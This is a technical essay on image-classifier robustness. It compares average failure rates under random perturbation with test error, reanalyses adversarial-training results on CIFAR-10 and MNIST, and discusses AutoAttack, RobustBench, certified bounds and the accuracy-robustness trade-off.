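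Many correctly classified images lie close to a decision boundary, which explains why the average error in the balls is higher than test error. But a single flat boundary per image probably doesn't explain the full 23-point gap. Curved boundaries, several other labels nearby and errors on the decoded centres could all contribute. Measuring the error at the centres would show whether the last of these does, and it takes one run of the classifier per image.

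### The ordering at smaller radii

At small radii, only images very close to a boundary can change label, and losses and recoveries nearly cancel. Let $g(t)$ be the density of images at signed distance $t$ from a flat boundary, with correctly classified images on the positive side. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$\mathrm{ACU} - e \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{6}\, g'(0)$$

where $g'(0)$ is the slope of the density at the boundary. If this slope is positive, images become more common towards the correct side, so the average failure rate is above test error at every sufficiently small radius. But the gap shrinks with the square of the radius, so halving a small radius cuts it to about a quarter.

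The normal distribution fitted above predicts an average failure rate of 14.7% at radius 8/255 and 9.0% at 2/255, compared with a test error of 8.54%. These figures probably overstate the effect of boundaries if other causes contributed to the 2022 result. The CIFAR-10 network that Robey and colleagues trained on random perturbations had a gap of only 0.05 points between the two rates at 8/255.

Sutton and colleagues confirmed that losses are rare under short noise, but they left out images the network misclassifies, so their results can't show whether recoveries are rarer still. The networks in all these experiments come from work first published between 2016 and 2023. The flat-boundary formula doesn't depend on a network's design, but the number of images close to the network's boundaries does, so these gaps can't be extrapolated to newer models.

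The error rate in the balls isn't guaranteed to exceed test error at small radii either. If misclassified images lie close to the decision boundary and correctly classified ones lie farther away, $g'(0)$ is negative, and a little random noise corrects more images than it causes to be misclassified.

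## Why adversarially trained models can fail less often in the balls than on the test set

Adversarial training almost doubled the test error of Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model but cut its pmi by more than two thirds, to well below the test error:

| Data set and training | Training error | Test error | pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal | 1.90% | 8.54% | 31.52% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.13% | 16.28% | 9.68% |
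| MNIST, normal | 0.51% | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 1.73% | 2.12% | 0.018% |

The 6.6-point gap on CIFAR-10 is too large to be chance. The pmi comes from 25,000 balls, and with roughly equal weights the choice of balls adds a standard error of at most 0.2 points. Dong and colleagues also report that ACU is below test error for their adversarially trained image models, although they only plot the values. The MNIST pmi is far below test error for both models, probably because of how the study weights and builds the balls, so that result is weak evidence about adversarial training.

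Dong and colleagues use robustness to explain whether ACU is above or below test error. They had already found ACU below test error on their two-dimensional data sets, which they attribute to the models there being much more robust than image classifiers. In their view the image results confirm the pattern, since ACU is above test error for the fragile models and below it for the robust ones. They add that adversarial training makes models more robust but less accurate. Accuracy did fall on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it rose slightly.

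Robustness can explain why one model makes fewer errors in the balls than another, but it is much less clear that it can explain why a model makes fewer errors there than on unperturbed images.

### What adversarial training changes in the balls

Dong and colleagues replaced every training image with a perturbed version. Their PGD attack took ten steps of 2/255, so starting from the image itself it could change a pixel value by at most 20/255, or about 0.078. They do not give the attack's maximum radius, but if it was the usual 8/255, the attack could change a pixel value by only 0.031. The balls in the CIFAR-10 test have a radius of 0.1. Even the cube of images whose pixel values all lie within 0.078 of the original's fills less than one part in $10^{324}$ of such a ball, so nearly every point in the test is outside the region that the attack searched.

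Adversarial training can still protect against random noise at the larger radius, because random changes to the pixels mostly cancel. Suppose a flat boundary depends on all 3,072 pixel values, with normally distributed weights. An attacker who can change each value by just 1/255 can move the image about 0.17 towards the boundary. If that attack doesn't change the label, random noise of radius 0.1 changes it only about 0.13% of the time. A model that resists even a very weak attack around an image should therefore give the same label in nearly all of the ball around it.

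Adversarial training also increased DeepFool's average perturbation from 0.0318 to 0.3368 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.1979 to 0.5141 on MNIST, which indicates a large improvement in robustness.

Dong and colleagues also compare single balls. Around the CIFAR-10 image whose misclassified share is 41.77% under normal training, the adversarially trained model's share is only $1.92 \times 10^{-22}$. The adversarially trained MNIST model's share around one digit is $1.93 \times 10^{-22}$. The networks were tested on different data at different radii, so such close agreement is unlikely to be chance. Both figures also match $e^{-50} \approx 1.929 \times 10^{-22}$. Splitting stops at a chosen minimum when it finds no errors, so both figures are probably that minimum rather than measured shares. If so, the procedure found no misclassified point in either ball.

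### How much recovery the robustness explanation needs

A model that is perfectly stable around every test image has no losses and no recoveries, so its ACU equals its test error. Making a model more stable reduces both losses and recoveries, but only recoveries can bring ACU below test error.

If the CIFAR-10 balls had been centred on the test images, with nearly equal weights, the loss and recovery identity would give

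$$0.0968 = 0.8372\,a + 0.1628\,(1-b)$$

and therefore

$$b \approx 0.405 + 5.14\,a$$

Even with no losses, the model would have to be right on 40.5% of the volume around the images it misclassifies. With a loss rate of 1%, the required recovery rate is 46%, and with a loss rate of 5% it is 66%. The model's predictions would therefore have to be extremely unstable around the images it misclassifies while staying extremely stable around the rest.

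This would be hard to achieve with a flat boundary. A misclassified image lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so the correct side takes up less than half of its ball. A recovery rate of 40.5% requires a typical distance to the boundary of only about 0.014, or about one sixteenth of a brightness step per pixel value. DeepFool's average perturbation for the same model is 24 times as large. That average covers all the images, and misclassified ones may well be closer to a boundary than the rest, but nearly all of them would have to lie almost exactly on it.

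A misclassified image could also sit in a small pocket of errors surrounded by correct predictions. Noise would then almost always move it out of the pocket, and the recovery rate around it could approach 100%. If two fifths of the misclassified images were in such pockets, the reported ordering would follow. A model trained only on perturbed images might also do slightly better when the test images are perturbed, although PGD perturbations look quite unlike random noise. Both explanations are possible in principle, but Dong and colleagues do not report the recovery rate, which would be the evidence for either.

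The PGD-trained SVHN network of Robey and colleagues has an average error only 0.10 points below its test error. If there are no losses, this gap requires a recovery rate of 1.1%. The radius was 8/255, so the noise was much weaker than in Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, but the result shows how small the effect can be when both errors are measured on the same images.

Dong and colleagues summarise their approach in a "conceptualised equation", in which reliability is generalisability times robustness. This equation is also hard to reconcile with the ordering. If generalisability is test accuracy and robustness is a share between 0 and 1, reliability can never exceed accuracy. The normally trained CIFAR-10 model fits, with a reliability of 68.48%, an accuracy of 91.46% and an implied robustness of 75%. The adversarially trained model has a reliability of 90.32% and an accuracy of 83.72%,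 so its robustness would have to be 108%. The equation is only meant as an intuition, but a value above 100% suggests that the accuracy and the reliability describe different sets of images.

### Which images supplied the centres

Dong and colleagues probably made their balls from the training and test images together. The 70,000 MNIST balls and the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images in the DeepFool comparison both match the size of the training and test sets combined. The description of the method also suggests this, since it starts from "the collected dataset", makes one ball from each image and then samples from these balls.

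The evidence is not conclusive, since Dong and colleagues call the centres "original data-points in the test set" in their conclusion. They also sampled with replacement, so the number of balls does not have to match the number of images. But drawing 25,000 balls from 10,000 test images would have been a strange use of computing time, because about 15,800 of the draws would have repeated an earlier ball. At the reported 6.74 seconds per CIFAR-10 ball, measuring those again would have taken about 30 of the 47 hours.

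If the centres did come from both sets, most were images that the model had already seen in training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so the adversarially trained model's error on unperturbed images from the combined set is

$$\frac{50{,}000 \times 0.0013 + 10{,}000 \times 0.1628}{60{,}000} = 0.028$$

Dong and colleagues do not make this calculation. It is an inference from their published error rates, and it assumes that each image was equally likely to supply a ball. Measured against the combined set, the two models no longer have opposite orderings:

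| CIFAR-10 | Normally trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.54% | 16.28% |
| Error on training and test images combined | 3.01% | 2.82% |
| pmi | 31.52% | 9.68% |
| pmi minus test error | +22.98 points | −6.60 points |
| pmi minus combined error | +28.51 points | +6.86 points |

On this account, random perturbations make both models worse. They add 6.9 points to the adversarially trained model's error, but its error at the centres of the balls is 13.5 points lower than on the test images, so its error in the balls is still below its test error. The normally trained model's error is also lower at the centres, by 5.5 points, but the perturbations add far more than that, so its error in the balls stays above its test error.

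With these centres, adversarial training still reduces the loss rate substantially, from between 29% and 33% for the normally trained model to between 7% and 10% for the adversarially trained one, depending on the recovery rates. This reduction is good evidence that adversarial training stabilised the model's predictions, but how pmi compares with test error is not.

The MNIST model would be a useful check because its training and test errors are close. After adversarial training, its error on the combined set is 1.79%, only 0.33 points below its test error. The lower clean error of any training images among the centres could therefore lower ACU by about a third of a point. If the plotted ACU is below test error by more than that, something else must contribute, such as recoveries or the way the study produced the centres.

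### The effect of decoded centres

A calculation from training and test errors also assumes that the model is as accurate on the centres as on the original images. If the centres are decoded images, the model's error on them is unknown.

Decoding could account for the whole difference between the combined error of 2.8% and the pmi of 9.7%. If the adversarially trained model mislabelled 9.7% of the decoded centres and its label never changed inside any ball, its average failure rate would be 9.7% with no losses or recoveries. A stable model's average failure rate equals its error on the centres, so the choice of centres matters more for more robust models.

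It is less likely that decoding makes the test images easier. If the centres came only from the test set, decoding would have to lower a perfectly stable model's error from 16.3% to 9.7%. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder reduces each image to 16 numbers, which can hold little detail, so a classifier trained on sharp photographs would probably do worse on the decoded copies, quite possibly much worse.

An error of 9.7% is surprisingly low for images reconstructed from so few numbers. The balls may have been centred on the original images, with the autoencoder used only to calculate the weights. The phrase "original data-points" in the conclusion fits this reading better than the description in the method does. If so, decoding has no effect on the errors, and the perturbations account for all 6.9 points.

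### Robust overfitting

Mixing training and test images matters so much because the adversarially trained model has memorised its training set. Its test error is about 125 times its training error, compared with 4.5 times for the normally trained model. Adversarial training lowered the training error from 1.90% to 0.13% while nearly doubling the test error.

Rice, Wong and Kolter studied a related problem, called robust overfitting, in 2020. As adversarial training continues, a network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images, but at some point it stops improving on new images or even gets worse. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that adversarial training "suffers significantly from overfitting". Dong and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the data and report only the final errors, so their results do not show when the gap opened.

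Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical limit on the gap between the adversarial loss on new images and on the training images. For $n$ training images, $T$ training steps with a gradually shrinking step size, and an attack of radius $r$, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{2A^2 + nAB}{C(n-1)}\,T \qquad\text{with}\qquad B = A + 4\beta r$$

Here $A$ and $C$ depend on how sensitive the model is to changes in its parameters, and $\beta$ depends on how quickly the gradient with respect to those parameters changes with the pixels. The expression approaches $(AB/C)\,T$ as $n$ grows, so more training images alone do not bring it down to zero. It rises with longer training and with the radius, but it is not zero even at a radius of 0. It is consistent with a wide gap after adversarial training, but as an upper bound it does not predict a gap of 16 points.

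An average failure rate measured mostly on training images is likely to be lower than the rate around new images, for two reasons. The model mislabels fewer of the training images at the centres of the balls, and it was adversarially trained on points around those centres. The 7% to 10% estimated above may therefore be too low for images that the model has never seen.

### Two robots with smaller overfitting gaps

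Dong and colleagues also tested adversarial training on two robots that recognise objects with YOLOv3, a network that locates and labels objects in a picture. They measured its accuracy by mean average precision, which combines how many objects the network finds with how many of its detections are correct, and averages the result over the types of object. A perfect score is 1, but one minus the score is not a misclassification rate, so it cannot be compared directly with ACU.

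| Robot | Normal, training images | Normal, test images | Adversarial, training images | Adversarial, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.814 | 0.801 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.906 | 0.917 | 0.847 | 0.854 |

The ground vehicle, a physical robot, has to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Half of the fall in its mean average precision on the test images after adversarial training came from the one-way sign, whose score dropped from 0.990 to 0.520. The score for the crossing sign barely changed, from 0.989 to 0.985. Dong and colleagues conclude from their ground-vehicle results that adversarial training may harm reliability if it reduces accuracy too much. For the underwater vehicle, which they tested in simulation, the loss of accuracy was smaller and adversarial training lowered the pmi.

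Neither robot's network shows the memorisation seen on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, their scores on training and test images differ by only about 0.01. When a model's accuracy also drops on its training images, an average over balls around those images includes the drop. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped only on new images, so an average dominated by training images would have missed most of the drop. This may be why the CIFAR-10 pmi did not show the trade-off seen on the ground vehicle, although the networks, tasks and accuracy measures differ too much for a firm comparison.

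The underwater vehicle example also shows that adversarial training can lower the average failure rate without memorisation. It can remove enough of the normally trained model's losses to outweigh some drop in accuracy. This does not establish whether either model's average failure rate is above or below its own test error.

### Training for average performance

Several methods train directly for good performance under random perturbations. Zhang and colleagues describe most of them with one formula,

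$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \mathcal{R}\big( L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \big) \Big] \qquad \delta \text{ drawn at random}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ turns the losses at the random points of a ball into a single number. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the mean, this is training on images with random noise. Robey and colleagues use the mean over the worst share of the draws, and another method uses the entropic value at risk, a smooth upper limit on that mean.

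A newer hybrid method goes back to using attacks. It runs PGD from several starting points and explores the decision boundary, looking for the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it. Training on that example should remove more misclassified volume than training on the one with the highest loss, which may lie in a tiny region of errors, but the search makes training slower.

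Zhang and colleagues compared these approaches in PRBench, using 229 models, seven data sets and ten network designs. They found that in most cases adversarial training improved resistance to random perturbations more than the methods designed for that purpose, and also improved resistance to attacks. The methods designed for random perturbations kept higher accuracy on unperturbed images and had smaller gaps between performance on training images and on new ones.

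PRBench concludes that probabilistic robustness generally comes "for free" with adversarial training. Whether this also means a lower ACU depends on how the paper's robustness score treats misclassified images. The formula measures how often a perturbed image gets its true label, so its average over the test set is average astuteness. But the paper's explanation of the formula describes the probability that the prediction stays the same, and by that definition a model that is consistently wrong would get a perfect score.

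In the SVHN experiments of Robey and colleagues, random perturbations add 0.19 points of error to the network trained with their method and remove 0.10 points from the PGD-trained one. The PGD-trained network therefore does better on the change in error. But its average error is 8.71%, compared with 5.19% for the other network, so it does clearly worse on ACU because it makes far more mistakes before perturbation. Ranking by stability and ranking by average astuteness can therefore favour different training methods, even at the same radius and on the same images.

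Claims about how much computation the methods need also differ. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents training against most perturbations as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, while Zhang and colleagues say the advantages of adversarial training come with little or no extra computation. Both can be true, since the computation grows with the number of attack steps in adversarial training and with the number of random draws in training against most perturbations.

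### A test with matched centres

The competing explanations for the CIFAR-10 ordering predict different results on the original test images. A tester could run the adversarially trained model once on each of the 10,000 test images and once on a random point in the ball of radius 0.1 around it, giving all the images equal weight. Test error and ACU would then be based on the same images, none of which were used in training.

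If the published ordering comes from recoveries, ACU should be near 9.7% and the recovery rate at least 40%. If it comes from the choice of centres, ACU should be close to or above 16.3%. ACU would be about 22% with no recoveries and the 7% loss rate inferred from the combined set, and it could be higher if the model is less stable around new images. These predictions differ enough that 1,000 test images would probably be enough to tell them apart. With a true gap of −6.6 points and no losses, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points.

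All 10,000 images require only 20,000 runs of the model, far fewer than splitting can take for a single ball. Dong and colleagues have also published the code for their CIFAR-10 and MNIST experiments, which should make it easier to repeat the comparison with the same network design and training.

Repeating the test on the training images would show how much of the ordering comes from memorisation. Using decoded copies of both sets would show the effect of the autoencoder. For each set of centres, the tester should record the error before and after the perturbation as well as the loss and recovery rates.

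The normally trained model needs the same test, preferably at more than one radius. At a radius of 0.1, it will probably still fail more often than the adversarially trained model. At the customary radius of 8/255, the flat-boundary fit predicts that it fails 14.7% of the time on average, while the adversarially trained model would fail 16.28% of the time even if its label never changed within a ball. Adversarial training could therefore reduce the average failure rate at 0.1 but increase it at 8/255.

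## Comparing accuracy under attack with test error

Published robustness results usually put adversarial accuracy next to clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images), and readers may be tempted to compare adversarial accuracy directly with test error. That comparison is misleading, because one figure is a success rate and the other is a failure rate. With $A$ for adversarial accuracy and $C$ for clean accuracy, test error is $1-C$, so

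$$A < 1 - C \quad\text{exactly when}\quad A + C < 1$$

Test error is 100% minus clean accuracy, so adversarial accuracy is below test error only when clean and adversarial accuracy add up to less than 100%. This can happen because a model fails under attack, is inaccurate even without an attack, or both.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, has plenty of examples. In April 2026 its main CIFAR-10 list had 99 models, tested against L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and the list also gives the lowest accuracy that any other attack has reached. These are four of the models:

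| Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Sum | Test error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 94.78% | 0.00% | 94.78% | 5.22% | 100.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 131.18% | 12.86% | 55.96% |
| Leading entry | 93.68% | 73.71% | 167.39% | 6.32% | 26.29% |
| Certified model | 44.73% | 32.64% | 77.37% | 55.27% | 67.36% |

Adversarial accuracy is below test error for the normally trained model (0% against 5.22%) and above it for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained one (44.04% against 12.86%). Training for robustness does not always put adversarial accuracy above test error. The certified model's designers trained it so that they could prove its robustness, but its adversarial accuracy is below its test error because it misclassifies more than half of the clean images. Adversarial accuracy is below test error for only seven of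 the 99 models, which are the normally trained model, the certified model and five defences that attacks have reduced to an accuracy of 7.4% or less.

Whether adversarial accuracy is higher than test error also depends on how hard the data set is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Its adversarial accuracy was 18.95%, below its test error of 46.17%. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench in April 2026 has an adversarial accuracy of 42.66%, above its test error of 24.78%.

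Dong and colleagues found that the average failure rate was higher than test error for normally trained image models and lower than test error for adversarially trained ones. The first two rows of the table do not contradict this finding, though they appear to show the opposite pattern if a reader mistakes adversarial accuracy for a failure rate.

### Natural error and boundary error

The like-for-like comparison is between test error and error under attack, $1-A$. An image counts as an error under attack if the classifier mislabels it from the start or if the attack finds a misclassified point in its ball. Error under attack therefore can't be lower than test error. It also can't be higher than worst-case unastuteness $U$, because an attack only counts failures that it has found:

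$$e \;\le\; 1 - A \;\le\; U$$

If a published error under attack is below the test error, the two figures probably come from different images. For example, Croce and Hein attacked only 1,000 ImageNet images to save time, and they note that some papers report adversarial accuracy on part of the test set. Alternatively, the evaluation may have counted a misclassified image as correct when an attack accidentally fixed the prediction.

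Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the worst-case failure rate into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Robust error is $U$ and natural error is test error. Boundary error is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within the radius of a decision boundary, so that some point in the ball gets the wrong label. With error under attack as an estimate of robust error, the normally trained model in the table has

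$$100.00\% = 5.22\% + 94.78\%$$

and Mądry and colleagues' model has

$$55.96\% = 12.86\% + 43.10\%$$

The leading entry has a test error of 6.32% and a boundary error of 19.97%. The boundary errors are lower bounds, since the attack may have missed some misclassified points.

This is the worst-case counterpart of the loss and recovery identity for ACU. It counts a loss in full, however small the misclassified region is, and has no term for recoveries. Dividing boundary error by clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images on which the attack succeeds, which is 100% for the normally trained model, 49% for Mądry and colleagues' model and 21% for the leading entry.

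Zhang, Xing and colleagues also turned the two parts into a training method called TRADES, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x' \in B} L(f(x), f(x')) \,\Big]$$

Here $f$ stands for the network's full output rather than just its label. The first term lowers natural error. The second lowers boundary error by penalising any difference between the outputs for the image and for the most different point in its ball, and it doesn't use the true label. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance. With a small network on CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.031 and a 20-step PGD attack, the results were:

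| $\beta$ | Test error | Boundary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.69% | 64.78% | 73.47% |
| 1 | 12.99% | 42.33% | 55.32% |
| 5 | 18.28% | 31.08% | 49.36% |

Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 increases test error by 5.3 points and reduces boundary error by 11.3 points. Someone who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the model with $\beta = 1$, which has lower test error but higher error under attack. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increases test error by only 0.25 points.

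### Why weak attacks overstate adversarial accuracy

An attack that finds no misclassified point may simply have searched badly. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to reduce this risk without any tuning for individual models, runs four attacks in turn. Each one works only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the radius and halves them when progress stalls, then continues from the best point found so far.
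2. The same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that bring the image closer to an error.

The second loss addresses a common cause of failure. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. When that probability is almost 1, the gradient is almost 0, and a computer may round it to exactly 0, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing a single label. Croce and Hein's alternative is

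$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_j$ is the score for label $j$, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. A constant factor cancels out of this ratio.

The choice of attack can completely change the result. One CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 93.52% classified 89.48% of images correctly under one attack and 0.00% under a second. Using only the first attack would have given an estimated boundary error of 4 points instead of 93.5. The defence's designers had reported an adversarial accuracy of 31.4%, which is above the test error of 6.48%, whereas the true adversarial accuracy of 0.00% is below it. A weak attack can therefore also reverse the misleading comparison between adversarial accuracy and test error.

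Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. For the remaining model, it was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which came from an evaluation that restarted PGD 180 times.

AutoAttack can also miss errors. The second-placed model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has an adversarial accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an attack adapted to its design lowers this to 73.10%. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the leaderboard, excludes models whose gradients are zero by design, whose output is random or which run an optimisation for every input. These features often defeat standard attacks without making the model much more robust.

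### What certified bounds add

The share of images that a certification method certifies is a lower bound on worst-case astuteness, whereas adversarial accuracy is an upper bound. The method calculates limits on the network's scores over the whole ball. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no attack within the radius can succeed. The limits are usually loose, so the method fails to certify some images that are in fact stable.

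For the certified CIFAR-10 model, the two limits are 32.24% and 32.64%, so its worst-case unastuteness is between 67.36% and 67.76%. A stronger attack could change the measured figure by at most 0.4 points. An MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested at a radius of 0.3 has a certified lower limit of 93.32%, an adversarial accuracy of 93.96% and a test error of 1.62%. On MNIST, a model can therefore have both a tight certificate and high clean accuracy, while the CIFAR-10 model has a test error of 55.27%.

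The leaderboard lists no such guarantee for its leading entry. That entry's adversarial accuracy of 73.71% is more than twice the certified model's, but a better attack could lower it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues leave certified limits out of their benchmark because such limits often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for models not trained for certification.

### Useful but fragile features

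Researchers disagree about why adversarial training usually raises test error. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the features that make a classifier accurate can also make it vulnerable to attack. They demonstrate this with an artificial data set whose labels are $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One strong feature equals $y$ in 95% of cases and $-y$ in the rest. Each of $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

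A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of $d$ weak features has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$, the average is centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta$ can move that center to three standard deviations on the wrong side, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. With 3,072 weak features, the required change is only about 0.11 per feature. The strong feature has a size of 1, so the same attacker can't reverse it, and a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

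No classifier can combine the advantages of both. To be more than 95% accurate on clean data, a classifier has to follow the weak features in at least some of the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong. The attack makes the weak features point to the wrong class in every case, including the 95% where the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish those inputs from the clean ones on which it follows the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean error of at most $\delta$ has an adversarial accuracy of at most $19\delta$. At 99% clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy is at most 19%, and at 96% it is at most 76%. More training data would not remove this limit, because it comes from the distribution itself.

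They also found signs of this on real images. Normally trained linear classifiers on MNIST gave weight to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarially trained ones ignored them. Normal training on only the more informative pixels produced a robust classifier, and adding the remaining pixels raised accuracy but lowered robustness. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but the benefit disappeared as the training set grew.

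### Separated classes and poor generalisation

Yang and colleagues argue that accuracy and astuteness do not inherently conflict for image data. They say that the artificial classes overlap, whereas standard image data sets are r-separated at the usual radii, so a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly astute must exist. Its scores also change slowly around each image, a property called local Lipschitzness. They blame current training methods, which either fail to make the scores smooth enough or generalise badly to new images.

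Their experiments measured smoothness as the largest change in a network's outputs per unit of L-infinity change, averaged over test images, so lower values mean a smoother network. They attacked CIFAR-10 models with ten steps of PGD at a radius of 0.031. Converted to errors, some of their results are:

| Training | Training error | Test error | Error under attack | Smoothness measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
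| Normal | 0.00% | 6.19% | 100.00% | 425.71 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 5.10% | 19.26% | 78.68% | 28.53 |
| Adversarial | 0.16% | 16.49% | 56.49% | 26.23 |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 1.07% | 15.54% | 51.42% | 13.05 |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$, with dropout | 3.40% | 15.31% | 47.68% | 8.13 |

The more robust models are smoother, but smoothness alone doesn't make a model robust. A network trained with the gradient penalty is almost as smooth as an adversarially trained one, but its error under attack is 22 points higher. The proof also requires the correct label's score to be well separated from the others, which the smoothness measure doesn't capture.

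The evidence for poor generalisation is stronger. The adversarially trained network's error under attack was 56.49% on test images but only 6.55% on training images, so the accuracy and robustness it learned in training did not carry over to new images.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. On SVHN, the lowest test error among the robust methods fell from 7.61% to 4.81%, and the gap with normal training shrank from 3.5 to 1.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the gap only shrank from 8.3 to 7.4 points. On MNIST there was no gap to close, since a larger network trained with TRADES had a test error of 0.41%, compared with 0.49% after normal training.

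The measured separation is weaker evidence against Tsipras and colleagues than it seems. In a sample of 50,000 examples from their artificial distribution with 3,072 weak features, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature. That is far larger than an attack of 0.11, yet no classifier could be both accurate and robust on new examples. In so many dimensions, a finite sample can be separated even when the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues take the lack of close pairs in the test sets as evidence that such pairs are rare, but a test set from the artificial distribution would have none either, so their absence doesn't settle whether the classes overlap.

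Their result shows that a good classifier exists for the images in the standard data sets, but not that any method could find it from the training images alone. The two explanations can both be partly right, as a network may lose some accuracy by giving up fragile features and some by memorising its training set.

### How large the cost is now

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with that of normally trained models. The average losses, in percentage points, were:

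| Data set, norm and radius | Against the best normally trained model | Against the same or a similar network design | Against the same design only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

Comparisons between models of the same design come closer to isolating the effect of training, but about half of them use a substitute design because nobody had published the accuracy of a normally trained model with the exact design. The averages also include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the L-infinity track lose an average of 5.85 points of test accuracy relative to the best normally trained model.

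That loss looks larger when counted in errors. The best normally trained CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has a test error of 0.5%, so the leading robust entry, at 6.32%, makes more than 12 times as many mistakes on clean images. Its test error is only 1.1 points higher than that of the normally trained model on the leaderboard itself, although the robust entry is a much larger network and had 300 million additional synthetic training images.

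Additional images have reduced the cost considerably. Three of the leaderboard's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with the same network design, WideResNet-70-16, illustrate this:

| Training images | Test error | Boundary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | 14.71% | 28.15% | 42.86% |
| With additional real images (2020) | 8.90% | 25.23% | 34.13% |
| With 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 6.75% | 22.56% | 29.31% |

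Both parts of the error fall together, whereas in TRADES raising $\beta$ lowers one but raises the other. This supports the view that much of the loss in accuracy comes from poor generalisation, although training methods also improved between 2020 and 2023. It doesn't rule out a smaller conflict of the kind Tsipras and colleagues describe. Measuring what remains would require training the same network design normally on the same synthetic images. Bunzel instead uses a smaller network trained without them.

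Combining networks can further reduce the test error of robust classifiers. One leaderboard entry mixes the outputs of a robust network and a more accurate one, and has a test error of 4.81% and an error under attack of 30.29%. Its test error is slightly lower than the 5.22% of the normally trained model on the leaderboard.

Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard doesn't reflect later work. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a clean accuracy of 89.85% on CIFAR-10 with just 50,000 synthetic images, 3.12 points more than an earlier method. Its test error of 10.15% is still higher than the 7.56% of a 2023 leaderboard model with the same design and 20 million synthetic images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses the internal representations of image generators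 as well as up to 50 million synthetic images. It claims greater robustness than earlier adversarial training without a loss of clean accuracy, but this doesn't mean that it matches the clean accuracy of normal training.

More data and larger networks may not remove all of the boundary error. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with network and data set size but levelled off near 90%. Part of the remaining error came from altered images that also fooled people, as some of the altered digits did in Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST experiment.
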